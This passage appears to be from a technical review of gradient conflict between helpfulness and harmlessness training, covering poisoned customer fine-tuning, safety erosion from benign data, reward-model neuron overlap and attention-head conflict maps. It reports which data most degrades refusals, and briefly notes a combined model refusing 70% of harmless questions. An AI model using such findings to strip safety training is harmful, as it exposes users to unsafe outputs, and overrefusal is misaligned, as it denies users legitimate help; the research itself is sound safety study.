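Averaging can hide conflicts. The inner product of two average gradients equals the average of the inner products over all pairs of examples. If the "kill" questions conflict sharply with refusal training while thousands of recipe and spelling questions agree with it slightly, the average can still be positive.

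### Cosines with poisoned fine-tuning data

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that lets customers fine-tune its aligned model on their own data. A customer may include harmful questions with compliant answers, through malice or carelessness. The company holds a small trusted set of harmful questions with safe answers. The paper measures the cosine between the gradients on the customer's data and the trusted set as the harmful share of the customer's data rises. The right-hand column below applies the condition above to these figures to show how many times as long as the trusted-set gradient the customer's gradient must be before an equally weighted step reduces safety.

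| Harmful share of customer's data | Gradient cosine | Length ratio at which safety falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | never |
| 25% | −0.05 | 20 |
| 50% | −0.09 | 11 |
| 75% | −0.13 | 8 |
| 100% | −0.16 | 6 |

The malicious and trusted examples came from the same collection, so the last row compares similar questions with opposite kinds of answer. These objectives should have opposite gradients if any do, but the cosine only reached −0.16. One likely reason is that much of each gradient reflects the particular words of the answers rather than the choice between helping and refusing. A cosine close to zero can therefore occur even when two objectives are clearly opposed.

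Cosines near zero can also accompany serious damage. Yi and colleagues tested a simple defence that mixes 100 safety examples into 1,000 from the customer. The fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of harmful test prompts with 5% harmful data, and to 37.5% with 25%. The cosine at 25% was just −0.05. With equal weights, the customer gradient would have to be about 20 times as long as the safety gradient to outweigh it. In this mixture, the safety data had only a tenth of the customer data's weight, so a ratio of about 2 would be enough. A model that already refuses well has little left to learn from refusal examples, so its safety gradient may well be that short.

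These experiments do not measure interference between ordinary helpfulness and harmlessness training. The negative values come from deliberately corrupted data. The clean data was, by default, sentences from film reviews, which the model had to label as positive or negative. A cosine of 0.02 on this data suggests that learning to classify reviews has little effect on refusals, at least at first. It does not show what happens when a model learns to give fuller answers to medical or legal questions, where helpfulness and harmlessness are both at stake far more often.

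### Comparing single examples

Comparing individual examples can reveal conflicts that an average would hide. Earlier research found that fine-tuning an aligned model to write insecure code made it behave badly in unrelated conversations, but not when the user requests in the training data explained that the flaws were wanted for teaching or testing. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared the gradients from these two kinds of examples in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, using 400 of each. The model's replies were identical in the two sets, so only the user's stated purpose differed.

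For each example, Giordani computed the gradient for one matrix of about 26 million entries near the end of the model, and compared all 800 gradients with one another. Gradients from the same set often pointed in similar directions, while those from different sets were often at right angles or had negative cosines. He takes this as a sign that the two framings would push training in different and possibly opposing directions.

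The similarity within each set is good evidence that the stated purpose alone changes the update. The negative values between sets are much weaker evidence of interference, because Giordani subtracted the overall average from the gradients before comparing them. Suppose two sets of equal size have average gradients of (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, so training on either set would help with the other. Subtracting the overall average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. With two sets of equal size, this subtraction always makes the set averages exactly opposite, however similar they were before. Only the uncentred gradients would show whether a step on one set harms the other. Giordani calls the evidence suggestive and warns that structural differences between the data sets could be responsible.

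### Small cosines in large models

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. In $n$ dimensions, the size of their cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.0002 for Giordani's matrix and about 0.00001 for a model with 8 billion weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a formal baseline. If safety depends on $d$ directions out of $n$ and an update is random, only about $d/n$ of the update's squared length falls along those directions. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task often harms safety in practice, and the paper contrasts this with the baseline, which predicts almost no harm.

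Gradients are not random, so a cosine of 0.01 in a large model may be hundreds of times larger than chance would produce. Even a small conflict can also add up over many steps. At a cosine of −0.01, each step along one objective's gradient harms the other objective 1% as much as an equally long step directly against the other's gradient. If the angle and lengths stayed constant, a thousand such steps would do as much harm as ten steps directly against that gradient.

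Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tried to find out which harmless training examples undo a model's alignment. They computed the cosine between each example's gradient and the direction from the aligned weights back to the original pretrained weights. Over the full model, the cosines were only around 0.006, even where the researchers found real correlations. They therefore introduced TopK-Cosine, which computes the cosine on only the 1,000 weights that alignment training had changed most within a chosen part of the model.

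TopK-Cosine, which Bach and colleagues present as easier to interpret, gave larger values than the ordinary cosine but was no more informative. In one matrix in the last layer of a small Qwen model, the ordinary cosine averaged 0.029 for examples with long gradients and 0.027 for examples with middling ones, while TopK-Cosine averaged 0.119 and 0.104. Across examples, the correlation with gradient length was 0.50 for the ordinary cosine and 0.41 for TopK-Cosine. Bach and colleagues found no such pattern in the middle layers of either model they examined.

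The sign of the cosine is also puzzling. The paper defines the gradient as that of the loss, and training moves the weights against it. A positive cosine between this gradient and the direction back to the pretrained weights would then mean that a training step moves the model away from those weights. Bach and colleagues instead interpret it as tentative support for the idea that these examples pull the model back towards its pretrained state. Perhaps their code uses the opposite sign. Either way, the measurement compares a gradient with a difference in weights, so it can't replace a comparison between the gradients of two objectives.

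Adapting TopK-Cosine to two objectives by keeping only the weights with the largest entries in the harmlessness gradient could give a cosine with the wrong sign. If the harmlessness gradient is (2, 1, 1, 1) and the helpfulness gradient is (1, −1, −1, −1), the full inner product is −1, so a step along either gradient harms the other objective. But the cosine over the first weight alone is +1. A cosine over selected weights predicts the effect of training only when training changes those weights and no others. Measurements on single attention heads or small subspaces have the same limitation.

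### Noise and the share of conflicting steps

In a language model, much of a batch gradient is noise from the particular examples in the batch. When the two batches are independent, this noise averages out of the inner product over many repeats. But it also makes both gradients longer, and dividing by their lengths pulls the cosine towards zero.

The experimenter can estimate how much by comparing two batches from the same data set. Without noise their cosine would be 1. If it is $\rho_h$ for the helpfulness data and $\rho_s$ for the harmlessness data, then roughly

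$$\cos_{\text{measured}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\rho_h\, \rho_s}$$

Suppose two helpfulness batches have a cosine of 0.25 with each other, and two harmlessness batches have a cosine of 0.04. The square root of the product is 0.1, so a measured cosine of −0.02 between helpfulness and harmlessness would correspond to a true cosine of −0.2. *SafeGrad* gives a single cosine for each mixture, so there is no way to know whether the 0.02 on the clean data differs from zero, though the steady fall over five mixtures is probably real.

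Noise is a bigger problem when counting conflicting steps. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same film-review task while also training it to refuse harmful requests. They report that the task and safety gradients had a negative inner product in "a large fraction" of steps, but give no number in the text. If the true gradients were perpendicular, noise alone would make the inner product negative in about half of all steps, so a large fraction would be expected even without any lasting conflict.

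This may also explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Yi and colleagues found no conflict between reviews and safety, while Gao and colleagues often found it, but an average close to zero is compatible with a sign that keeps changing. The safety objectives also differed. *NeuronGuard* trains the model to refuse both normally and with its most safety-relevant neurons switched off, and it penalises differences between the two conditions. Ordinary harmlessness training doesn't require the model to refuse without those neurons, and this extra requirement may well interfere more with other tasks.

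Gao and colleagues found better evidence of interference when they simply added the two gradients. Accuracy on the reviews was 59%, not far above guessing, compared with 92% when they removed the opposing component from one gradient at each conflicting step. Something in the combined update was clearly hurting accuracy, at least with this safety objective.

### The update that training really makes

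The change formula holds for any direction $d$, but measurements usually use a raw gradient for $d$. Most developers train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, whose steps differ from the raw gradient. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Weights with consistently small gradients therefore move about as far as weights with large ones.

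On its first step, Adam reduces every entry of the gradient to its sign. A helpfulness gradient of (3, 1) becomes (1, 1), and its inner product with a harmlessness gradient of (−1, 1) changes from −2 to 0. The raw gradients conflict, but the step leaves harmlessness unchanged. Adam can also create a conflict. If the helpfulness gradient is (1, 3) and the harmlessness gradient is (−2, 1), their inner product is +1 and they appear to agree, but Adam's step is again (1, 1), which lowers harmlessness by 1.

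Later steps also carry momentum from earlier batches, so a batch of ordinary requests may move the weights partly in a direction left over from a batch of dangerous ones. Yi and colleagues trained with AdamW but compared raw gradients, so their cosines don't measure the angles between the actual updates. An experimenter can avoid this problem by recording the change in each weight during an update and taking the inner product of those changes with $g_s$. A simpler method is to compute the harmlessness loss on a fixed set of examples before and after the update.

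Reinforcement learning adds another gap, because the studies above all computed gradients on stored text. A supervised gradient raises the probability of a given response, however unlikely the policy is to produce it. A policy gradient averages over what the policy does produce. Consider a prompt on which the policy either refuses, for a reward of 1, or complies, for a reward of 0. Let $p$ be the probability of refusing and $z$ the model's internal score for refusing over complying, so that $p = \sigma(z)$. Then

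$$\nabla \log p = (1-p)\,\nabla z \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla J = \nabla p = p\,(1-p)\,\nabla z$$

The supervised gradient on the left and the policy gradient on the right point in the same direction, but the policy gradient is shorter by a factor of $p$.

On a batch of several prompts, the supervised gradient and the policy gradient also point in different directions. Suppose the policy refuses one harmful request half the time and another only 1% of the time. The supervised gradient gives the two prompts weights of 0.5 and 0.99, so the second dominates. The policy gradient gives them 0.25 and about 0.01, so the second contributes very little. If learning to refuse the second request is what interferes with helpfulness, a supervised measurement will show a conflict that would barely affect reinforcement learning at that stage. The conflict could appear later, once the policy refuses the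 second request more often. A developer who trains with reinforcement learning should therefore sample rollouts, score them and compare the resulting policy gradients, even though these are noisier.

### What happens after the first step

A cosine applies only to the weights at one moment, but training may take thousands of steps. Springer and colleagues argue that a fine-tuning run can start out perpendicular to all the directions that safety depends on and still curve towards them. They assume that the aligned model is already as good as it can be on safety. The safety gradient is then zero, so the change formula predicts no effect from any step, and the gradient cosine is undefined.

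A model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, is enough to show how the damage arises. Let the safety loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda y^2$, so that safety depends only on $y$ and is perfect at $y = 0$. Let the task reward be $x + \gamma x y$. Starting from $x = y = 0$, training on the task alone moves the weights at the rates

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 1 + \gamma y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \gamma x$$

The first step doesn't change $y$, so it doesn't affect safety. But as $x$ grows, the reward starts to increase with $y$. After a short time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ is about $\gamma t^2/2$, so the safety loss is about $\lambda\gamma^2 t^4/8$. Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. With $\lambda = 8$ and $\gamma = 1$, the loss is about 0.0001 at $t = 0.1$ and about 0.06 at $t = 0.5$.

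Springer and colleagues prove that early damage grows at least this fast in a large model under three conditions. Safety must depend strongly on a few directions, the task gradient must start out nearly perpendicular to them, and the curvature of the task objective must bend the path towards them, as $\gamma$ does in the example. The damage they call "structurally inevitable" is therefore inevitable only for models and tasks that meet these conditions. The proof also models training as an idealised smooth path rather than the steps of a real optimiser.

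This argument applies to fine-tuning on a task alone. If each batch in the example also contained safety data, the safety gradient would start pushing $y$ back as soon as it left zero. Curvature therefore matters more when someone fine-tunes a finished assistant than when a developer trains on both goals throughout, though the cosine between the two gradients can also change sign during joint training.

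### Training on one objective and testing the other

A more direct way to measure interference is to train a model on one objective and test it on the other. The result reflects factors that the cosine similarity between gradients leaves out, such as the optimiser's rescaling, the curvature of the loss and the accumulation of small effects.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used such a test to check whether gradient conflict explains why fine-tuning on harmless examples damages safety. After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, models that had given almost no unsafe answers to harmful prompts gave them up to 85.7% of the time. The damage was comparable whether the examples were picked from the top of a gradient-based ranking, from the bottom or at random. Earlier work had blamed a few unusual examples whose gradients conflict with safety, but if those were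 the only cause, a training set without them should be safe.

They conclude that conflict from unusual examples is enough to break safety but isn't necessary, and they trace the damage to changes in the model's last layers. Elsewhere in the paper they make the stronger claim that gradient conflict is not the primary cause. The experiment is strong evidence against using initial gradients to choose safe training data, but it doesn't quite support this claim, because examples that don't conflict with safety at the first step may conflict with it twenty steps later, as in the model with $x$ and $y$.

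The length of a gradient may be a better predictor than its direction. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples, chosen in three ways, from Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers. They then measured how often each model responded unsafely to harmful requests.

| Examples used for fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B, unsafe responses | LLaMA-3.1-8B, unsafe responses |
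|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradient length close to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Chosen at random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Longest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples with the longest gradients raised the rate of unsafe responses about four times as much as those near the median in Qwen2.5-7B, and about seven times as much in LLaMA-3.1-8B, though none of them were related to harm. Cosine similarity ignores gradient length, so it would not capture this effect. In longer runs through four tasks, examples with the shortest gradients preserved safety even better, but reduced task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

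It isn't clear that gradient length itself causes the damage. The examples with the longest gradients had answers averaging only 11.5 tokens, compared with about 55 for the middle group. About 44% of them were classification tasks and short-answer questions, which an aligned assistant would normally answer at greater length. The model may have been learning to answer tersely and losing its refusals in the process, much as safety examples with hardly any thinking seem to have damaged reasoning. Bach and colleagues tried clipping the gradients, which caps their length, but in the longer runs this reduced unsafe responses on Qwen2.5-7B only from 36.7% to 31.2%. Choosing examples near the median reduced them to 10.2%. They infer that the particular examples matter, not just the size of the updates. That may be right, but they trained with AdamW, which largely cancels a uniform change in gradient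 length, so clipping might have had little effect anyway.

A direct test shows that damage occurred, but not why. It also can't predict how a model would perform if trained on both goals at once, because the second goal's gradient could then correct the first's. Direct tests therefore work best alongside gradient measurements. A developer can train on the real mixture with the real optimiser, and every few hundred steps record each goal's policy gradient and the policy's performance on a fixed set of prompts for that goal. If helpfulness falls whenever the harmlessness part of the update points against the helpfulness gradient, and holds steady otherwise, interference is a plausible cause. The developer can test this by removing the opposing part of the update in a second run.

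## What the analyses assume about shared parameters

Two objectives can interfere only through weights that both depend on. If helpfulness doesn't depend on a particular weight, the helpfulness gradient is zero there, and that weight adds nothing to the inner product of the two gradients. With $c$ standing for the weights that both objectives depend on,

$$g_h \cdot g_s = g_h^{(c)} \cdot g_s^{(c)}$$

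and if there are no such weights, the inner product is exactly zero. Separate weights would also prevent the gradual damage from curvature that Springer and colleagues describe, since no amount of helpfulness training could move a weight that affects harmlessness.

Restricting safety training to a few weights doesn't remove the sharing. If a developer does all the safety training in a single layer, the model still uses that layer to answer mathematics problems, so the training can make those answers worse.

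In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through every layer, so nearly every weight affects both objectives at least slightly. Sharing weights doesn't by itself imply interference. In Anthropic's 2022 study, article summarisation shared its weights with harmlessness and did no visible damage. An analysis that infers interference from shared weights has to assume that both objectives depend heavily on the same weights and that training on each changes those weights in different directions. Many analyses also assume that the overlap is spread evenly over the network and stays the same during training.

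The cosine for the whole network is a weighted sum of the cosines for its parts:

$$\cos\varphi = \sum_b w_b \cos\varphi_b, \qquad w_b = \frac{\|g_h^{(b)}\|\,\|g_s^{(b)}\|}{\|g_h\|\,\|g_s\|}$$

Here $b$ runs over the parts of any division of the weights, such as layers. A part with a cosine of −0.9 contributes little to the total if either gradient has a small norm there, and a total near zero can result from strong conflict in some parts and agreement in others.

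### Reward models trained on one goal or both

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models to study how helpfulness and harmlessness share a network. They started from six pretrained models, three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each one in three ways, on the helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 study, on the harmlessness comparisons, and on both, using three random seeds each time. The mixed models received all the data that the single-goal models did, whereas Anthropic had kept the total amount of data fixed. The table gives accuracy on held-out comparisons of the kinds each model was trained on.

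| Starting model | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Mixed | Mixed minus average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% | −4.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% | −3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% | −5.9 |
| SmolLM2 135M | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% | −6.1 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% | −4.0 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% | −1.0 |

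Every mixed model did worse than its single-goal counterparts. The shortfall shrank with size in SmolLM2 but not in GPT-2. The SmolLM2 result fits Anthropic's finding that larger reward models handle the mixture better. The mixed GPT-2 large models varied much more between seeds than the others.

Tanwar and Atanasova then tested the models on 25 tasks from public benchmarks, 17 for helpfulness and eight for harmlessness. They measured how much of the single-goal models' behaviour survived in the mixed model. If $C_h$, $C_s$ and $C_{\text{mix}}$ are the sets of test items that each model gets right,

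$$\text{retention} = \frac{|C_{\text{mix}} \cap (C_h \cup C_s)|}{|C_h \cup C_s|}$$

Retention averaged 0.567 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.6225 on the harmlessness tasks, which Tanwar and Atanasova take as a sign of substantial interference.

This measure makes the mixed model look worse than it is, because it credits the single-goal models with everything that either of them gets right. XSTest, for example, contains harmful requests and harmless ones that use alarming words. For each request, the reward model chooses between two responses, so guessing would score 50%.

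| Reward model | Requests it should refuse | Requests it should answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51% |
| Mixed | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75% |

The harmlessness-only model prefers refusals for almost any request, and the helpfulness-only model prefers answers. Only the mixed model distinguishes usefully between the two kinds of request. Its retention is still below 1 on both halves of the test, because on each half the usual preference of one single-goal model is nearly always correct.

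The lowest retention scores are also hard to interpret. Some tasks pair a correct answer with a worse one that looks better at first glance. On one of these, the harmlessness-only model chose correctly 74% of the time, the helpfulness-only model 23% and the mixed model 21%. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes reward models harder to deceive. But the same harmlessness-only models picked the better answer in only 16% of one ordinary set of instruction-following pairs. A general preference for less helpful-looking answers would explain both results, and losing that preference would not really be losing a skill. On another task, the models chose the best of four answers between 19% and 37% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. Retention on it was 0.25, which a mixed model would get by choosing at random.

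Accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore better evidence than retention that joint training hurts performance. Even when the mixed models ranked two responses correctly, their scores were closer to zero than the single-goal models' scores, so a policy trained on the mixed models' scores would probably receive a weaker signal.

### Neurons that both goals use

To look inside the reward models, Tanwar and Atanasova ranked neurons, the individual units in a transformer's feed-forward layers, by their average activation on each kind of data. They compared the top 10% in the helpfulness-only model with the top 10% in the harmlessness-only model and found that about half were in both sets. This seems to mean half of each set, because they report that the shared neurons are under 5% of all neurons. If half of the combined set were shared, the shared neurons would be 6.7% of all neurons.

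Two random samples, each containing a tenth of a network's neurons, would share about 5% of their combined set. But the selected neurons lie mostly in the late layers, and random neurons drawn from the same layers in the same proportions overlapped by 30%. More than half of the overlap beyond chance therefore comes from the neurons for both goals being concentrated in the same layers.

Much of the rest may have little to do with either goal. The researchers selected highly active neurons, and some of these may be active on any conversation. The single-goal models also started from the same pretrained weights, so they would share such neurons. Comparing them with a reward model trained on something unrelated, such as article summaries, would show how much overlap to expect whatever the training goal.

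Tanwar and Atanasova next ablated the selected neurons by setting their activations to zero. In the harmlessness-only model, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness-only model, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. They infer that neurons serving one goal inhibit the other.

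A simpler explanation is that ablation made the models' choices more random. On nearly every task with two possible answers, accuracy moved towards 50%. The harmlessness-only model's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 71.2% on XSTest requests it should refuse, and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on those it should answer. A model that starts far below chance on the opposite goal will improve when anything weakens its preferences.

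In the mixed model, ablating the shared neurons lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the neurons linked to only one goal lowered neither score by more than 1.2 points. This is good evidence that the shared neurons matter to both goals, although neurons that rank high on both kinds of data may just be the most active ones in the network.

To test for conflict, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from each single-goal model into the mixed model. They scored a task +1 if both copies moved its accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. The shared neurons' average score was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.375 for random neurons, and −0.039 on helpfulness tasks, compared with +0.088. The evidence for opposition therefore comes almost entirely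 from the harmlessness tasks.

Even there, the result doesn't show that the mixed model's goals compete for these neurons. One single-goal model almost always prefers refusals and the other almost never does, so copying any neuron that carries this preference from each of them should push the mixed model in opposite directions. A mixed model can use one neuron for both goals if the neuron is active on a question about killing a dog and inactive on one about killing a process. Whether training can teach the model that distinction depends on the gradients, which can't be read from activations.

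These models are also small by current standards, and they only score responses. The effects varied between them, and ablation changed very little in GPT-2 large.

### Conflict concentrated in some attention heads

An attention head is one of several parallel units in a transformer layer that determine which earlier tokens influence the current one. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured conflict separately for each head in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared gradients on 500 harmful prompts with those on 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. "Utility" in this study means benchmark accuracy, which leaves out most of what people want from a helpful assistant.

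The conflict score of a head $h$ is the product of two terms:

$$C(h) = O(h)\,S(h)$$

$$O(h) = \frac{1 - \cos\big(g_{\text{safe}}(h),\, g_{\text{util}}(h)\big)}{2}, \qquad S(h) = \exp\big(\tilde H_{\text{gen}}(h) - \tilde H_{\text{safe}}(h)\big)$$

The first term is 0 when the gradients for the head point the same way, 0.5 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are opposite. For the second term, the researchers switched off one head at a time and recorded how much benchmark accuracy and the refusal rate changed. $\tilde H_{\text{gen}}$ and $\tilde H_{\text{safe}}$ are the head's percentile ranks on those two measures, from 0 to 1. A head gets a high score if its gradients conflict and it affects benchmark accuracy more than refusals.

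When the first term is converted back into cosines, the quarter of heads with the most conflict in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average cosine of about −0.26, and the quarter with the least had about +0.34. The average over all heads was close to zero. Sorting the heads by a noisy measurement exaggerates the extremes, but the spread suggests that the gradients agree in many heads and that a single cosine for the whole network would hide this.

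Cai and colleagues then trained the models on 10,000 safety examples, half harmful requests and half harmless ones. They updated either all the heads or only a quarter of them. Each entry below gives the average accuracy on four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, followed by the average score on three safety tests.

| Heads trained | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
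| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

The choice of heads to train clearly matters in Qwen and Mistral, where training the highest-conflict quarter lost 13 to 18 points more than training the lowest-conflict quarter. But most of the advantage of training the lowest-conflict quarter over training all the heads came from training fewer heads. In Llama, training a random quarter kept 21 points that full training lost, and choosing the lowest-conflict quarter kept another 3.5.

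Part of the damage was a change in how the models answered. After training on all its heads, Llama answered a word problem about frogs with only the number 66, when the correct answer was 81. Its accuracy on such problems fell from 87.4% to 20.8%. The model seems to have stopped reasoning step by step, as with the safety examples that contained hardly any thinking. That can't be the whole explanation, because its score on MMLU fell too, by 13 points, and MMLU only requires it to give a letter.

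The map of conflicting heads is not very stable. When Cai and colleagues computed it from 100 MMLU questions instead of 500, training the highest-conflict quarter of heads in Qwen preserved an average accuracy of 73.9, almost as high as the 74.7 from training the lowest-conflict quarter. When they used 100 mathematics problems instead, the best quarter to train was the third-highest in conflict for Llama and the second-highest for Qwen. They suspect that switching off one head at a time underestimates the importance of heads used in long chains of reasoning, because other heads can compensate.

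The paper reports correlations of 0.94 to 1.00 between a quarter's conflict score and the knowledge lost for each point of safety gained, but each correlation rests on only four points, one per quarter. Gradient conflict alone did much worse, with a correlation of −0.13 in Llama. The published sensitivity scores also don't fit the formula, which should put about half the heads below 1. The lowest quarter in Llama averages 1.13, so the researchers may have calculated $S(h)$ somewhat differently.

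### Adapters and experts

Cai and colleagues trained the heads with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weight matrices and learns a small correction to each. For a matrix $W_0$, the model uses $W_0 + BA$, where $A$ has only a few rows and $B$ has the same number of columns. This number, called the rank, was 32 in the study. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, so two objectives can conflict only in how they update these weights.

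Training usually starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$. If $G$ is the gradient for the full matrix, the gradient for $B$ is $GA^\top$ and the gradient for $A$ is zero at the first step. For two objectives, the inner product over the adapter is then

$$\langle G_h A^\top,\; G_s A^\top \rangle = \langle G_h A^\top A,\; G_s \rangle$$

The adapter receives only the projection of each gradient onto 32 random directions, out of 4,096 for a matrix in Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over many random choices of $A$, the inner product of two projected gradients is proportional to the one for the full matrix, but a single choice can give a different value or even a different sign. A measurement on the full weights therefore doesn't show whether two objectives will conflict in an adapter. Low rank could also make the objectives compete more, since both have to change the weights through the same 32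 directions.

If helpfulness and harmlessness have separate adapters but both are active together, the output still depends on both adapters, and so does each objective. If only one adapter is active for each request, training for one goal can't change the other's adapter, but the system has to choose which one to use. That choice again requires telling a harmful request from a harmless one that resembles it.

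In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. If harmful and ordinary requests went to entirely different experts, the experts would contribute nothing to the inner product, but the attention layers and the router still would. Complete separation seems unlikely for the hardest cases, since two questions that share nearly all their words may well use many of the same experts. An experimenter can check this by computing the inner product for each expert and recording how often each kind of request uses that expert.

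### Is safety confined to a few directions?

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, looked for shared directions instead of shared components. They studied models that already refuse harmful requests and are then fine-tuned on mathematics, code or harmful data. For each weight matrix, they broke the gradient down into perpendicular directions with strengths $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ (a singular value decomposition), and calculated how much of its squared length lay in the strongest $k$:

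$$\text{CER}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ten strongest directions accounted for 85% of the safety gradient, 45% of the mathematics gradient and 35% of the code gradient. Results were similar for the other two models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety occupies a small subspace, and that fine-tuning on other tasks disturbs it because those tasks use many more directions.

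The wording of the safety examples could produce the same pattern. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum with one term per token, and each term has a single direction. Short texts therefore produce few directions, and similar texts repeat the same ones. Refusals tend to be short and alike. The paper's own training method uses one safety example, with the answer "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." To separate the two explanations, researchers could measure the gradient on harmless answers that are equally short and repetitive.

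The paper also reports that one safety example is enough to find the subspace, because the directions found from it overlap by more than 0.8 with those from a full batch. The overlap measure divides by the size of the smaller subspace, so it equals 1 whenever the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger. A subspace of ten directions inside one of a thousand would score 1 while missing the other 990. The result is therefore informative only if the two subspaces are similar in size.

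A small safety subspace wouldn't by itself mean that other tasks conflict with it. To test for conflict, Zhang and colleagues tracked the gradient cosine at each fine-tuning step. The cosine was strongly negative for harmful data, as expected. For mathematics and code, it oscillated around zero and was often negative. The paper describes these benign tasks as mostly conflicting with safety, but noise alone could explain the frequent negative values.

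Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after five passes over the mathematics data, and to 28.5% after five passes over the code data. But when the researchers removed the conflicting part of the update wherever the inner product was negative, Mistral's rate fell from 23.6% to 1.8% after mathematics training. Blocking harmful steps could at best have kept the rate at 23.6%, so the remaining steps probably improved safety.

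The oscillation is also relevant to whether overlap stays fixed during training, but a single series can't show whether it reflects real change or noise. Cai and colleagues computed their map only once, before training, and acknowledge that the conflicting heads may shift. Researchers could test this by computing two maps from separate halves of the data at one checkpoint and a third map at a later checkpoint. If the third map differs from the first two by more than they differ from each other, the overlap has changed.

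### Training separately and adding the changes

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, tested how well the two goals coexist by training them apart and then combining the weights. They used DPO on a dataset that labels responses for both helpfulness and harmlessness. From one starting model, they trained a helpful model, a harmless one, and two opposites with the labels swapped. Subtracting each opposite from its counterpart gives a preference vector, and the final model adds both vectors to the starting weights:

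$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_h(\theta_{h+} - \theta_{h-}) + \eta_s(\theta_{s+} - \theta_{s-})$$

The coefficients $\eta_h$ and $\eta_s$ set the strength of each goal without further training. To a first approximation, adding the helpfulness vector $v_h$ changes harmlessness by $\eta_h\, g_s \cdot v_h$, so the effect depends on whether the weight change for one goal, taken as a whole, worsens the other.

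With both coefficients at 1, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's automatic helpfulness score rose from 0.25 to 1.39, and its harmlessness score rose from −2.27 to 3.59. Liang and colleagues call the trade-off a "relatively low alignment tax". Both scores improved a good deal even though the final model stores both goals in the same weights, which counts against the idea that overlap always means serious conflict.

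The amount of conflict depended on how the researchers trained the vectors and which goals they combined. They compared PPO and DPO using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama architecture and the same two goals. The combined model scored higher on both goals with PPO, but it refused 70% of harmless factual questions, compared with 10% with DPO. In the 3-billion-parameter model, adding a vector for honesty raised helpfulness from 1.39 to 2.27, whereas adding one for psychological support lowered helpfulness to 1.04 and harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.91.

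Cosines between weight changes need careful interpretation, because some of the change from training has little to do with its goal. Measured from the starting model, the changes from training on normal and swapped labels had cosines between −0.47 and −0.71, although the labels were exact opposites. If the two changes are equally long and $\varphi$ is the angle between them, they share a fraction $(1+\cos\varphi)/2$ of their squared length, here between 14% and 27%. DPO may teach a similar style whichever response it favors. A helpful model and a harmless model could share this part too, so a positive cosine between their weight changes wouldn't prove that the goals agree. Subtracting the weights of a model trained on the opposite labels removes much of the shared part.

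Another problem for PPO is that its results vary widely with the random seed. The DPO preference vectors had cosines of 0.999 across seeds, while the PPO vectors had cosines of only 0.26 for helpfulness and 0.21 for harmlessness. Under the noise correction used for gradients, a true cosine of −0.5 between the PPO helpfulness and harmlessness vectors would be measured as about −0.12. PPO-trained weight changes could therefore conflict strongly even if the measured conflict is weak.

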